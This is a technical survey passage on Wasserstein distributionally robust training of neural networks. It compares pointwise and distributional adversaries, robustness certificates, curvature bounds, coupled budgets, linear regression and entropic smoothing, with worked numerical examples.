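The first term shrinks like 1/√T, the rate of stochastic gradient descent on an ordinary smooth non-convex loss. The second term comes from inexact searches and does not shrink with T. Both terms grow without limit as γ falls towards the threshold and λ towards zero. The theorem guarantees only a small average gradient, so training may still end at a poor local minimum in θ. If the loss is also convex in θ, which it is not for a deep network, the method converges to the optimum at the rate 1/√T.

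### An upper bound at every radius

By weak duality, the worst-case expected loss over the W_2 ball of radius ε is at most

γε² + (1/n) Σ_i φ_γ(θ, z_i)

for every γ and every ε. Sinha and colleagues call this bound a certificate of robustness. Strong concavity makes the global maxima it needs computable, and also limits the damage from stopping early. If the gradient of the function being maximised has length g at the stopping point, the computed surrogate is too small by at most g²/(2λ) (own calculation). With λ = 1 and g = 0.01, that is 0.00005, which one can add to the bound to keep it valid.

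In the z² example, requiring strong concavity loosens the bound. The loss has a second derivative of 2, so H = 2 and strong concavity requires γ > 1. At γ = 2 the bound for ε = 0.1 was 0.02, twice the true W_2 worst case. The optimal multiplier is γ = 1, exactly where strong concavity is lost. The function to maximise, (1 − γ)z², is then zero everywhere, so every point in [−1, 1] is a maximiser (own calculation). At γ = 2 the only maximiser is the original data point, so the penalised objective equals the ordinary loss.

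The bound is not always loose. Let z_i* be the maximiser for z_i and define the attained radius ε̂ by

ε̂² = (1/n) Σ_i ‖z_i* − z_i‖².

Moving every training point to its maximiser z_i* produces a distribution inside the ball of radius ε̂ whose expected loss is the average of L(θ, z_i*). At ε = ε̂, the term γε̂² cancels the transport cost inside the surrogates, so the bound equals this average and is therefore exact.

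Moving the data in the example from 0 to 0.1 shows this. The maximiser for a given γ is 0.1γ/(γ − 1), if this lies in [−1, 1], so the attained radius is 0.1/(γ − 1). The true worst case for ε = 0.1 is 0.2² = 0.04, and the ordinary loss is 0.01 (own calculation).

| γ | Attained radius ε̂ | Bound for ε = 0.1 | Share of the error left after one ascent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 83% |
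| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 33% |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.121 | 9% |

Here γ = 2 is the correct penalty and is well inside the range where the inner problem is concave. Unlike in the earlier case, the loss has a nonzero slope at the data point. When the slope is zero, the adversary can gain from moving only through curvature, and strong concavity rules that out.

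The same bound holds for any sample, including a held-out labelled test set. It also bounds the pointwise objective at the same ε, because that objective is never larger than the distributional one. To extend the bound to the unknown population, Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term, which they concede may be too large for security-critical use.

### Little robustness, at a radius known only afterwards

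Strong concavity limits how far the adversary moves. The distance from z to its maximiser is at most ‖∇_z L(θ, z)‖/(2γ − H), so the attained radius shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/γ once γ is well above the threshold (own calculation). Sinha and colleagues accept this limit, claiming efficient guarantees for small to moderate perturbations and describing their method as one more heuristic for large ones.

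Sinha and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, were near the point where strong concavity starts to fail. They set γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37, and found the inner problem strongly concave for 98 per cent of the training images. When they halved γ to allow a stronger adversary, concavity failed for more than 10 per cent. If the surrogates for the other images were exact, a failed search on 2 per cent of them could make the average surrogate too small by at most 0.02Δ, where Δ is the loss range (own calculation). In that sense the guarantee weakens gradually, but it remains a guarantee only if one adds this amount to the average surrogate.

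The attained radius ε̂ depends on the trained network as well as on γ. As training flattens the loss around the data, the adversary gains less from each move, so ε̂ falls even though γ stays the same. A fixed-radius adversary would instead look for other moves that use its full radius. Someone who needs protection at ε = 0.1 must therefore train with several values of γ and see which network attains about that radius.

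Sinha and colleagues answer that the certificate holds at any radius and is tightest at the attained radius, ε̂. In their plots for a synthetic data set and for MNIST, the bound nearly equals the worst-case test loss near ε̂ and stays above it elsewhere. They omit the statistical error term from these plots. They also compute the worst-case test loss by gradient ascent on the same kind of penalised problem, so if the search missed the true maximum, both curves would be distorted and the error might not be visible.

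Training with a fixed γ can still give parameters that are optimal for the original problem. Suppose θ minimises the average surrogate for a given γ. Then γ is also the best multiplier for that θ at radius ε̂, because the bound is exact there. Changing θ or γ alone therefore cannot improve the dual objective. If the loss is convex in θ, the pair is optimal for the original problem with radius ε̂. For a neural network, this shows only that the pair is a stationary point of that problem (own calculation).

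### Networks with kinks

A ReLU network has no finite H, since its slope jumps where a unit switches on. For example, with L(z) = max(0, z), a data point at −0.1 and γ = 1, the function to maximise is max(0, z′) − (z′ + 0.1)². Its value and slope are both 0 at the data point, so gradient ascent started there never moves. The true maximum is 0.15, at z′ = 0.4. Gradient ascent fails in this way for every data point less than 1/(4γ) to the left of the kink, so a larger γ narrows the region of failure but does not eliminate it (own calculation).

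Sinha and colleagues recommend a different activation, the exponential linear unit (ELU), which computes z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z. Its slope is continuous and changes by at most 1 per unit change in z. With an ELU in the example, any γ above 1/2 makes the problem strongly concave, and ascent from −0.1 reaches 0.4. In a two-dimensional test where one class is a disc and the other is the region around it, their method produced a symmetric decision boundary with ELUs and a lopsided one with ReLUs.

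Smoothness does not remove the NP-hardness of the search, though. The function log(1 + e^(kz))/k rounds off the corner of a ReLU, is never more than 0.69/k from max(0, z), and has a curvature of up to k/4. Staying within 0.01 of the ReLU requires a k of about 69, which gives a single unit a curvature of about 17 (own calculation). A smooth network can thus come as close as one likes to a hard ReLU instance, but H becomes large. The condition γ > H/2 then excludes precisely the strong adversaries for which the search would be hard.

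### How large is the curvature of a deep network?

Nobody knows H exactly for a deep network, and it changes with every update of θ. One approach from Sinha and colleagues is to compute the matrix of second derivatives at each training point and check that its largest eigenvalue is below 2γ. They call this check approximate. It measures curvature only at the training point, but the guarantee requires the condition to hold at every point the search might reach.

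Their other reply is a formula that bounds H from above. For layer j, let s_j be the operator norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a network of k layers with an ELU after each, define

α_j = s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_j and β = α_k (α_1 + α_2 + … + α_k).

With the usual softmax loss for classification, H is at most √2·β + α_k². Other smooth activations add constants of their own.

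Because the norms multiply, the bound grows quickly with depth. Five layers with norms of 1 give H ≤ 8.1. Norms of 2 raise this to about 3,800, and ten layers with norms of 2 give about 4 million (own calculation). The true curvature may be far smaller, since the formula assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. Sinha and colleagues warn that choosing γ to satisfy the bound may not make the network appreciably more robust.

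Their experiment on photographs of 120 dog breeds illustrates the problem. For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, the curvature bound was vacuous even with smooth activations. They therefore froze most of the network, trained only a small ELU classifier on top, and let the adversary perturb the features that the frozen layers extract. The curvature bound for this classifier was 822.5, so any γ above about 411 would have satisfied the condition, but they used γ = 100,000. The inner search converged, as the theory predicts, but with so large a γ, a loss gradient of length 1 could move the features by at most 0.000005 (own calculation). They also trained the whole network against pixel changes with γ = 1, with no guarantee that the inner searches succeeded.

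### Bounding the surrogate from above for one hidden layer

Gradient ascent can underestimate the surrogate, so the certificate is invalid if the search fails to find the maximum. An upper bound on the surrogate keeps the certificate valid for every γ, whether or not the inner problem is concave, although the bound may be loose. Wang et al. derive such a bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their bound is the ordinary training loss plus a regularisation term, which they compute by solving a low-rank optimisation problem.

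A simple bound of this form shows how a low-rank problem can come in (own calculation, not Wang et al.'s derivation). If the loss rises by at most K per unit of distance, the adversary gains at most Kr − γr² by moving a distance r. The largest value of this is K²/(4γ), so

φ_γ(θ, z) ≤ L(θ, z) + K²/(4γ).

Adding γε² and minimising over γ recovers the training loss plus Kε. How tight this is depends on how sharp a value of K one can find.

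Suppose the network computes Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x) and the loss has a slope of at most 1 in this output. For each pattern of active units, the gradient of the output is the sum of a_j w_j over those units, so K is at most the largest norm of this sum over all on-off patterns. For the two-unit network max(0, x_1) + max(0, −x_1), which equals |x_1|, this gives K = 1, the true slope. Multiplying the norms of the two layers instead gives 2, which makes the regularisation term four times as large.

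With h hidden units there are 2^h on-off patterns, too many to list. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each on-off choice with a unit vector and optimises over the matrix of inner products between these vectors. This problem is convex, and its maximum is an upper bound because it allows every on-off pattern as well as other solutions. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) also interprets the matrix as inner products of vectors, for pointwise certificates, and shows that the relaxation is exact in that setting when all the vectors lie on one line.

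The matrix becomes very large for wide networks. Wang et al. use Burer–Monteiro factorisation, which stores the vectors instead of the matrix and keeps them short. For 1,000 hidden units, vectors of length 20 need 20,000 numbers, while the matrix has about 500,000 distinct entries. The factorised problem is no longer convex. In the construction above, a search that stopped at a poor local maximum would understate K. The certificate would therefore again depend on reaching a global maximum, but of one problem for the whole network instead of one for each data point.

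Wang et al. develop the bound and the certificate for several classes, with the output layer held fixed. Their analysis of the training algorithm covers only the case of two linearly separable classes. They test the method on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and add a ten-class MNIST run to check that the multiclass version trains.

*Tight Robustness Certificates* (2025) also uses the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks. It computes both upper and lower bounds on the distributional worst case. The lower bounds rise as the calculation includes more of the activation patterns that inputs can reach. On a toy classifier with eight hidden units, it plots these bounds beside the loss that a PGD attack achieves. The gap between an upper and a lower bound limits how loose either can be, whereas a certificate alone gives only an upper bound and no limit on its looseness.

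## How close is the pointwise worst case to the distributional one?

Fixing γ allows a separate search at each data point, but the radius can no longer be set directly. Ordinary adversarial training also searches each point separately, and it keeps the radius ε. It would be a convenient substitute for distributional training if the two objectives had nearly the same value at the same ε. The gap between them depends on the order q and on how evenly the loss responds to changes at different data points.

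### Equality for W_∞, inequality for finite q

If W_∞(ρ, ρ0) ≤ ε, some transport plan from ρ0 to ρ moves no mass further than ε. The mass that starts at z_i ends at points whose loss is at most the largest loss within ε of z_i. Averaging over the training points shows that E_ρ[L(θ, z)] cannot exceed the pointwise objective. Moving every z_i to the highest-loss point within ε gives a distribution inside the ball whose expected loss equals the pointwise objective. The pointwise and distributional objectives are therefore equal for every θ, whatever the shape of the loss.

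Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, start from this equality and treat ordinary attacks as the q = ∞ case of a larger family. When ρ0 is not a finite sample, the argument must also ensure that the worst points depend measurably on z. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, credit Zhang, Yang and Gao with the general proof.

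As the earlier comparison of the adversaries showed, the pointwise objective never exceeds the distributional one for finite q, so using it as a proxy may understate the distributional risk. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, add that the ball of radius ε shrinks as q increases, so the adversary with q = ∞ is the weakest.

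### Two ways to beat a uniform budget

To see when the inequality is strict, let G_i(u) be the largest increase in loss that the adversary can achieve at z_i by spending at most u on transport:

G_i(u) = max { L(θ, z′) − L(θ, z_i) : ‖z′ − z_i‖^q ≤ u }.

The pointwise adversary has a transport budget of ε^q at every point, so it raises the average loss by (1/n) Σ_i G_i(ε^q). The distributional adversary may give each point a different budget u_i, as long as the average is at most ε^q, and may also split a point's mass (own calculation).

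Dividing the transport budget unevenly between points helps when a little more transport increases the loss more at some points than at others. Splitting the mass at a point helps when G_i grows faster than in proportion to u. For instance, moving half the mass at z_i at a transport cost of 2u and leaving the rest in place gives a gain of ½G_i(2u) for an average cost of u, which is then more than G_i(u). If every G_i is concave and all of them have the same slope at ε^q, neither tactic helps and the two objectives are equal.

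The z² example isolates the effect of splitting because all the data lie at 0. For u ≤ 1, G(u) = u^(2/q). When q = 2, G is linear, and the pointwise value equals the W_2 worst case of 0.01. When q = 1, G(u) = u², so the adversary does best by sending a tenth of the mass to an endpoint. This gives a W_1 worst case of 0.1, while the pointwise value is still 0.01.

This relative mismatch grows as the radius shrinks. The W_1 worst case equals ε and the pointwise value equals ε², so at ε = 0.001 the pointwise value is only a thousandth of the W_1 worst case.

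### A bound proportional to the radius

Piat, Fadili, Jurie and Da Veiga, who work at the aerospace group Safran and at research institutes in Caen and Rennes, bound the difference between the objectives. Their work first appeared in 2022 as *Regularized Robust Optimization with Application to Robust Learning*. The later manuscript puts the distributional problem in its title, although its algorithm minimises an approximation to the pointwise objective. The link between the two is Proposition 3.1, which applies to a compact data space, a continuous loss and all θ in a bounded set:

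0 ≤ distributional objective − pointwise objective ≤ Cε,

where C does not depend on ε. Piat and colleagues conclude that the pointwise problem can stand in for the distributional one as long as ε is not too large.

The left inequality has already been established. For the upper bound, Piat and colleagues assume that the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. Duality then gives the familiar upper bound on the distributional objective, the ordinary training loss plus Kε. They then replace the ordinary loss with the pointwise objective, which is at least as large. The manuscript describes C as a constant that depends on q and K, but C = K is enough (own calculation).

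The proof relies on a finite K, which the proposition's stated condition doesn't guarantee, because it limits the change in the loss only by some increasing function of distance, which need not be linear. Take L(z) = √max(0, z), with half the data at 0 and half at −0.5, and let q = 1. For small ε the pointwise value is ½√ε. The distributional constraint also allows moving only the half at 0, by 2ε, which gives ½√(2ε), so the difference is at least 0.2√ε. As ε falls, that exceeds any fixed multiple of ε (own calculation). This hardly matters for neural networks with bounded weights and inputs, because the usual losses then have a finite K.

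### Ordinary training satisfies the same bound

A more serious problem is the last step of the proof. Stopping one line earlier gives

0 ≤ distributional objective − ordinary training loss ≤ Kε,

which is the same bound, with the same constant, for a method that makes no attempt at robustness (own calculation). So does any objective that lies between the ordinary loss and the distributional one. Training against an adversary who may alter a single pixel of each image would qualify too.

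The bound implies that if θ minimises the pointwise objective, its distributional objective is within Kε of the best achievable. But the same is true of parameters that minimise the ordinary loss. When ε is small, all these objectives are close because the adversary can change little, so their closeness doesn't show whether the pointwise proxy captures the adversary's effect.

Better algebra would not make the proposition true. Suppose the loss rises with slope K from a share s of the data points and is flat around the rest. With q = 1, the distributional adversary uses its whole budget on the points where the loss rises, which increases the average loss by Kε. The pointwise adversary increases it by sKε (own calculation). As s shrinks, the difference approaches Kε and the pointwise objective approaches the ordinary one.

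A useful comparison has to look at the *premium*, the amount by which each adversary raises the ordinary training loss.

### The premiums for small perturbations

A small move of z_i can increase the loss by up to about g_i times the distance moved, where g_i = ‖∇_z L(θ, z_i)‖_* is the dual norm of the input gradient. The pointwise adversary moves every point by ε, so it raises the average loss by about ε times the average of the g_i.

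The distributional adversary chooses distances r_i to maximise (1/n) Σ g_i r_i, subject to (1/n) Σ r_i^q ≤ ε^q. Let q* be the exponent for which 1/q + 1/q* = 1. Hölder's inequality limits the sum to εΥ, where

Υ = ( (1/n) Σ_i g_i^(q*) )^(1/q*),

and the choice r_i = ε(g_i/Υ)^(q*−1) reaches that limit. The distributional premium is therefore about εΥ. For q = 2, Υ is the root mean square of the gradient norms and each point moves in proportion to its own gradient norm. For q = ∞ the exponent q* is 1, every point moves by ε, and Υ is the ordinary mean.

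The premium for finite q is larger than the pointwise premium whenever the gradient norms differ. Suppose that 90 per cent of the points have a gradient norm of 0.1 and 10 per cent have a gradient norm of 2. For q = 2, the mean square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.409, so the premium is about 0.64ε. The pointwise premium is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2)ε = 0.29ε, or 45 per cent of the premium for q = 2 (own calculation). Other orders give the following values.

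| Order q | Premium | Distance moved at the steep points | Distance moved at the flat points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.93ε | 4.64ε | 0.01ε |
| 2 | 0.64ε | 3.13ε | 0.16ε |
| 3 | 0.46ε | 2.09ε | 0.47ε |
| 10 | 0.32ε | 1.22ε | 0.88ε |
| ∞ | 0.29ε | ε | ε |

If K = 2 here, Proposition 3.1 allows the objectives to differ by up to 2ε, and the actual difference for q = 2 is 0.35ε. Ordinary training, which has a premium of zero, differs from the distributional objective by 0.64ε. The pointwise proxy is therefore closer to the distributional objective than ordinary training is, and the expansion can be used to calculate how much closer.

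In general, for q = 2, the distributional premium is √(1 + c²) times the pointwise one, where c is the standard deviation of the gradient norms divided by their mean (own calculation). In the example, c is almost 2. A well-trained classifier probably has uneven gradients too, because the usual classification loss is nearly flat around images the network classifies correctly and confidently, and steep around the few it gets wrong.

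Multiplying the pointwise adversary's radius by this factor would match the premiums for one network but not for another. A second network could have the same ordinary loss as the one in the example but a gradient norm of 0.35 at every point. For small ε, its premium would be 0.35ε under both the pointwise adversary and W_2, while the uneven network in the example has a premium of 0.29ε under the pointwise adversary and 0.64ε under W_2. Pointwise training would therefore favour the uneven network, and distributional training would favour the even one (own calculation).

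### How far the expansion holds

Bai and colleagues take the expansion from a 2021 theorem by Bartl and colleagues and state it for every q above 1 and a Lipschitz loss, with an error that becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks. García Trillos and García Trillos require q ≥ 2 and bounded second derivatives in the input, but they bound the error by a constant times ε², with the same constant for all parameters.

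The z² example shows why their theorem requires q ≥ 2. All the gradients are zero in this example, so the first-order premium is zero for every q. At q = 1.5 the true worst case is ε^1.5, which becomes small relative to ε as ε falls but exceeds any multiple of ε². At q = 1 it equals ε, so the expansion fails even at first order (own calculation). Under W_1, moving a small share of the mass a long way adds little to the distance, so the slope of the loss far from the data matters as much as the slope at the data.

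With Euclidean distance and q ≥ 2, the error is at most Hε²/2, where H is the curvature limit from the previous section (own calculation). For the small dog-breed classifier of Sinha and colleagues, the computed bound on H was 822.5. If Υ = 1, the premium εΥ exceeds this error bound only when ε is below about 0.0024. The true error may be far smaller, because 822.5 is an upper bound on the curvature.

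Kinks in the loss make the first-order expansion inaccurate at even smaller radii. If all the data lie at −0.001 and the loss is max(0, z), the gradient and the first-order premium are both zero. But at ε = 0.01, both the pointwise and the W_2 adversary move the data across the kink to 0.009 and raise the loss by 0.009 (own calculation). The expansion is accurate only when the moves are short compared with the distance to the nearest kink, and a ReLU network with many units may have kinks very close to any image.

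### Training with a gradient penalty

The expansion suggests a training method with no inner search at all. García Trillos and García Trillos minimise

(1/n) Σ_i L(θ, z_i) + ε ( (1/n) Σ_i g_i^(q*) )^(1/q*).

The added term penalises parameters for which the loss is sensitive to the input. Several groups had already trained networks with penalties on the input gradient, some using double backpropagation. One backpropagation pass computes the input gradient, and a second pass computes how its size changes with θ. García Trillos and García Trillos model very deep residual networks as a differential equation in which depth plays the role of time. For these networks, the extra computation is a constant factor that does not grow with the dimension of the data.

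For small ε and q between 2 and ∞, this penalised objective can be a better proxy than the pointwise one. Its error is of order ε² under the smoothness conditions above, whereas the pointwise objective with q = 2 has an error of 0.35ε in the example. A minimiser of the penalised objective also comes within order ε² of the best distributional value. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, so the bound, unlike Proposition 3.1, distinguishes robust training from ordinary training.

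The drawback is that the penalty depends only on the slope at the training points. It is zero in the z² example, although even the pointwise adversary raises the loss there. A network that is flat at the training points and steep right beside them would have a low penalty but little robustness. A pointwise search accounts for the whole neighbourhood if it finds the maximum.

Finite q also creates a problem for stochastic gradient descent, which needs the objective to be an average over data points. For q = ∞ the penalty is such an average, and García Trillos and García Trillos point out that this suits stochastic methods. For q = 2 it is the square root of an average, and averaging the penalties computed in separate minibatches gives too small a value. In the example, the correct penalty is 0.64ε, but the minibatch penalties average 0.54ε with ten points per batch and 0.29ε with one point,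 where the W_2 penalty reduces to the pointwise one (own calculation).

### Keeping one budget for all the points

Another proxy, the coupled surrogate, keeps the shared budget and gives up only the splitting of mass:

max { (1/n) Σ_i L(θ, z_i′) : (1/n) Σ_i ‖z_i′ − z_i‖^q ≤ ε^q }.

Gao and Kleywegt showed that forbidding splits lowers the worst-case average loss by at most order 1/n. This is because some worst-case distribution, if one exists, splits the mass of at most one training point. Sending all of that point's mass to the nearer of its two destinations keeps the plan within budget and changes the loss of only that point, which has weight 1/n. The average loss therefore falls by at most Δ/n, where Δ is the loss range (own calculation). With 60,000 images, that is less than 0.002 per cent of Δ.

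This bound is more informative than Proposition 3.1. It holds at every radius, and neither ordinary nor pointwise training satisfies it, because the gap between their objectives and the distributional one does not shrink as n grows. In the z² example with ten data points at 0, the coupled surrogate for q = 1 moves one point to an endpoint and gives 0.1, which is the exact W_1 worst case (own calculation).

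The joint search over mn unknowns is still the obstacle. For a neural network it is also non-concave, so solving it exactly is as unrealistic as solving the separate searches exactly. The coupled surrogate becomes practical when the loss has a simple enough shape or when a heuristic search is good enough.

### Linear regression, where the comparison is exact

Stefansson and colleagues study the case where the model is linear, the loss is the squared error, and the adversary can change the inputs but not the labels. Let e_i be the error of the model on training point i. For every q from 2 to ∞, they prove that the distributional objective equals

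max { (1/n) Σ_i (|e_i| + t_i‖θ‖_*)² : t_i ≥ 0, (1/n) Σ_i t_i^q ≤ ε^q }.

Stefansson and colleagues interpret this as adversarial training in which every data point has its own radius t_i and all the radii share one constraint. It is the coupled surrogate with no error at all. In terms of the cost u = t^q, the gain at a point is

2|e_i|‖θ‖_* u^(1/q) + ‖θ‖_*² u^(2/q),

which is concave in u when q is at least 2, so splitting never helps (own calculation). Below q = 2 the squared error grows too fast for the distributional objective to be finite, unless θ is zero. The pointwise objective remains finite. Proposition 3.1 excludes this case by requiring a compact data space.

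The two ends of the range have closed forms:

q = 2: ( √((1/n) Σ_i e_i²) + ε‖θ‖_* )²

q = ∞: (1/n) Σ_i (|e_i| + ε‖θ‖_*)².

The second formula is ordinary adversarial training. When perturbations are measured in the maximum norm, the first corresponds to the square-root Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Statisticians proposed it so that they could set the strength of the penalty without knowing how noisy the data are.

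Expanding both squares shows that the two objectives differ in only one term. The W_2 objective has 2ε‖θ‖_* times the root mean square error, and the pointwise objective has 2ε‖θ‖_* times the mean absolute error. The first-order expansion gives exactly the same difference, because the gradient norm at point i is 2|e_i|‖θ‖_*. If the errors are normally distributed, the mean absolute error is about 80 per cent of the root mean square error. With a root mean square error of 1, ‖θ‖_* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary loss is 1, the pointwise objective is about 1.17 and the W_2 objective is 1.21 (own calculation).

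Pointwise training is thus a fairly good proxy here, and it is exact for a model that fits every training point. All the e_i are then zero, and the objective is ε²‖θ‖_*² for every q from 2 to ∞ (own calculation). This is consistent with another result of Stefansson and colleagues for models with more coefficients than data points. When the radius is small enough, the optimal coefficients are the smallest ones that fit the data exactly, and when it is large enough, they are all zero.

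Stefansson and colleagues also prove error bounds for the whole range of q. With a suitable radius, the error in recovering the true linear relation at the training inputs shrinks like 1/√n, or like 1/n under further conditions on the data and the number of non-zero coefficients. The required radius depends on a ratio with the noise in both numerator and denominator, so doubling all the noise leaves the radius unchanged. Researchers already knew this property separately for the square-root Lasso and for adversarial training, and the distributional view covers both cases with one result. These bounds rely on the linear model, and a deep network lacks its closed forms and concave gains.

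### Attacks that spend one budget

For neural networks, Bai and colleagues turn the first-order solution into an attack on a whole data set. Each step moves every image in its own steepest direction, by a distance proportional to (g_i/Υ)^(q*−1), and then projects the attacked data set back into the Wasserstein ball. With q = ∞ and the maximum norm, all images move by the same amount and the attack is ordinary PGD. With q = 2, an image with twice the gradient norm moves twice as far.

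This freedom requires a different loss for the attack. The usual classification loss often has its largest gradients at images that the network already misclassifies, where further movement causes no new errors. Bai and colleagues therefore use a loss that, for a correctly classified image, equals minus the difference between the outputs for the correct class and the runner-up, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest outputs. Outputs of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, give −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 (own calculation). The loss rises to 0 as the image approaches the decision boundary. Beyond the boundary they set it to 0, so its gradient is zero and the remaining budget goes to other images. In their tests this loss worked better than the usual alternatives.

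Like PGD, the attack produces a distribution inside the ball, so the expected loss under that distribution is a lower bound on the worst case. Because the attack follows local gradients, it can find uneven divisions of the perturbation budget across examples more easily than large moves of individual examples. In the z² example, it would not move if it started at the data, because the gradient there is zero.

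### Training with a shared budget

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, use the attack for training. They build on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the largest change a perturbation can cause in the network's output. TRADES limits the perturbation of every image to the same radius, and their version replaces this limit with a W_2 budget of 8/255 over the data set, with pixel changes measured in the maximum norm. This budget would let the adversary move a quarter of the images by 16/255 each and leave the rest unchanged (own calculation).

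A fixed penalty γ would not set the budget in advance. Prescribing the budget does, but it couples the data points again, because both Υ and the projection depend on the whole training set. Υ also changes with every update of θ.

Bai and colleagues get round this by giving each minibatch its own budget. For each batch they estimate Υ from a random tenth of the training set and blend the result into a running average. They then compute the same quantity Υ_B for the batch alone and allow it the radius

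ε_B = εΥ_B/Υ.

In the example with gradient norms of 0.1 and 2, a batch of ten images would receive a radius of 0.16ε if none were steep and 1.72ε if three were (own calculation). If θ stayed fixed, the attacks on the batches would together form an admissible attack on the full training set. Since θ changes after every batch, the total budget holds only approximately during training.

The attack and the parameter update use different losses. The attack allocates its budget using the score based on the lead of the correct class. This score is flat for misclassified images, so it provides no gradient for training the network on them. The update therefore uses cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. As a result, training does not exactly minimise the function that the attack maximises, and the gradient formula for the fixed-penalty method does not apply because it requires a single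 loss.

Bai and colleagues use the method to fine-tune networks that already resist pointwise attacks, for at most 20 passes through the data. Before fine-tuning, they either reset the last layer to random values or add a little noise to all the weights. They report that this improved resistance to distributional attacks and preserved pointwise robustness, though the gains were smaller for networks previously trained with 20 to 100 million synthetic images.

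## How does entropic smoothing turn the inner maximum into an average?

Attacks with a shared budget, like PGD, follow gradients to look for high-loss perturbations, but they aren't guaranteed to find the worst one. Entropic smoothing avoids this search by replacing the largest loss near a data point with an average over all allowed perturbations, in which high losses count exponentially more than low ones.

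### A maximum over distributions, with a charge for concentration

Fix θ and a data point z, and let B be the set of perturbations u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε. The pointwise objective needs

M(θ, z) = max { L(θ, z + u) : u in B }.

The inner maximum stays the same if the adversary picks a probability distribution μ on B to maximise the expected loss E_μ[L(θ, z + u)], because it can do no better than put all the mass on a worst perturbation.

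Piat and colleagues then make concentration costly. They subtract τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(μ, uniform) from the expected loss:

M_τ(θ, z) = max over μ { E_μ[L(θ, z + u)] − τ KL(μ, uniform) }.

The divergence is zero for the uniform distribution on B and infinite for any distribution that puts positive mass on a single point, so the adversary has to spread its mass. The reference distribution covers the whole neighbourhood of z, so the adversary can put mass away from the training points, whereas a Kullback-Leibler ball around the training sample would confine it to them.

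The maximum has a closed form, the smoothed maximum:

M_τ(θ, z) = τ log E_B[exp(L(θ, z + u)/τ)],

where E_B is the average over uniformly distributed u. To see why, write S for the average inside the logarithm, and let μ_τ be the distribution whose density relative to the uniform one is w(u) = exp(L(θ, z + u)/τ)/S. Taking logarithms gives L(θ, z + u) = τ log S + τ log w(u). For any μ with density p relative to the uniform distribution, KL(μ, uniform) is E_μ[log p], and therefore

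E_μ[L(θ, z + u)] − τ KL(μ, uniform) = τ log S − τ KL(μ, μ_τ).

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The largest value is therefore τ log S, and only μ_τ attains it. This argument requires neither concavity nor a search over u.

The identity is much older than its use here. Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, calls the finite-sample version the Donsker–Varadhan formula and cites papers from the 1990s that smooth min-max problems in this way. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives the version for an adversary who lowers an expected value, which reverses both signs.

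### Log-sum-exp and the Gibbs weights

For a finite list of numbers x_1, …, x_d, the usual smooth substitute for the maximum is log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of exp(x_i). It exceeds the maximum by at most log d (*An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, 2025), or by at most τ log d with a temperature τ. Entropic smoothing averages the exponentials instead of summing them, which subtracts τ log d, so the result never exceeds the true maximum.

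Suppose that B contains only three perturbations, with losses 1, 0.9 and 0. The smoothed maximum is 0.99 at τ = 0.01 and 0.92 at τ = 0.1, and it approaches the average loss, 0.63, as τ grows without bound (own calculation).

The maximiser μ_τ is a Gibbs distribution, which weights each perturbation in proportion to exp(loss/τ). At τ = 0.1, the three perturbations have weights of 73, 27 and 0.003 per cent. A difference in loss of τ changes the weight by a factor of 2.7, and a difference of 10τ changes it by a factor of about 22,000.

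Training on the smoothed maximum amounts to adding uniform random noise to the inputs at very high temperatures, and approaches ordinary adversarial training at very low ones. The smoothed maximum lies between the average and the largest loss over B. It can fall below the ordinary loss at z if z is a peak of the loss (own calculation).

### The gradient

Differentiating τ log S with respect to θ brings down a factor 1/τ from the exponent, which cancels the τ in front:

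∇_θ M_τ(θ, z) = E_B[ w(u) ∇_θ L(θ, z + u) ].

The gradient of the smoothed loss is the average of the loss gradients under the Gibbs distribution. PGD training uses the gradient at the one perturbation its search returns, whereas the smoothed gradient averages over all perturbations in B, with most of the weight on those whose loss is within a few τ of the maximum. The loss must be differentiable in θ, but it need not be concave or even differentiable in u. In practice, the average over B is estimated from random samples, which adds sampling error.

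### Several worst perturbations

If a single perturbation maximises the loss, the Gibbs distribution concentrates on it as τ falls to 0, and the smoothed gradient tends to the loss gradient there. Le bounds how fast this happens. Let s be the share of B on which the loss is within δ of the maximum. The Gibbs distribution puts at most exp(−δ/τ)/s of its mass on perturbations whose loss is 2δ or more below the maximum. This is because each of them has at most exp(−δ/τ) times the exponential weight of any perturbation within δ of the maximum, and the perturbations within δ fill a share s of B.

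When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the true maximum may have a kink in θ, where it has no single gradient. The usual generalisation of the gradient is the Clarke subdifferential, which here consists of all weighted averages of the loss gradients at those perturbations. Piat and colleagues show that every limit of the smoothed gradients as τ falls belongs to this set.

Under stronger smoothness conditions, the limit is also known. If the worst perturbations form separate smooth pieces of different dimensions, all the mass concentrates on the piece with the highest dimension. A ridge of worst perturbations therefore gets all the mass, and an isolated peak of the same height gets none. Along a piece, the mass is proportional to one over the square root of the product of the curvatures in the directions leading away from it, so flatter parts get more.

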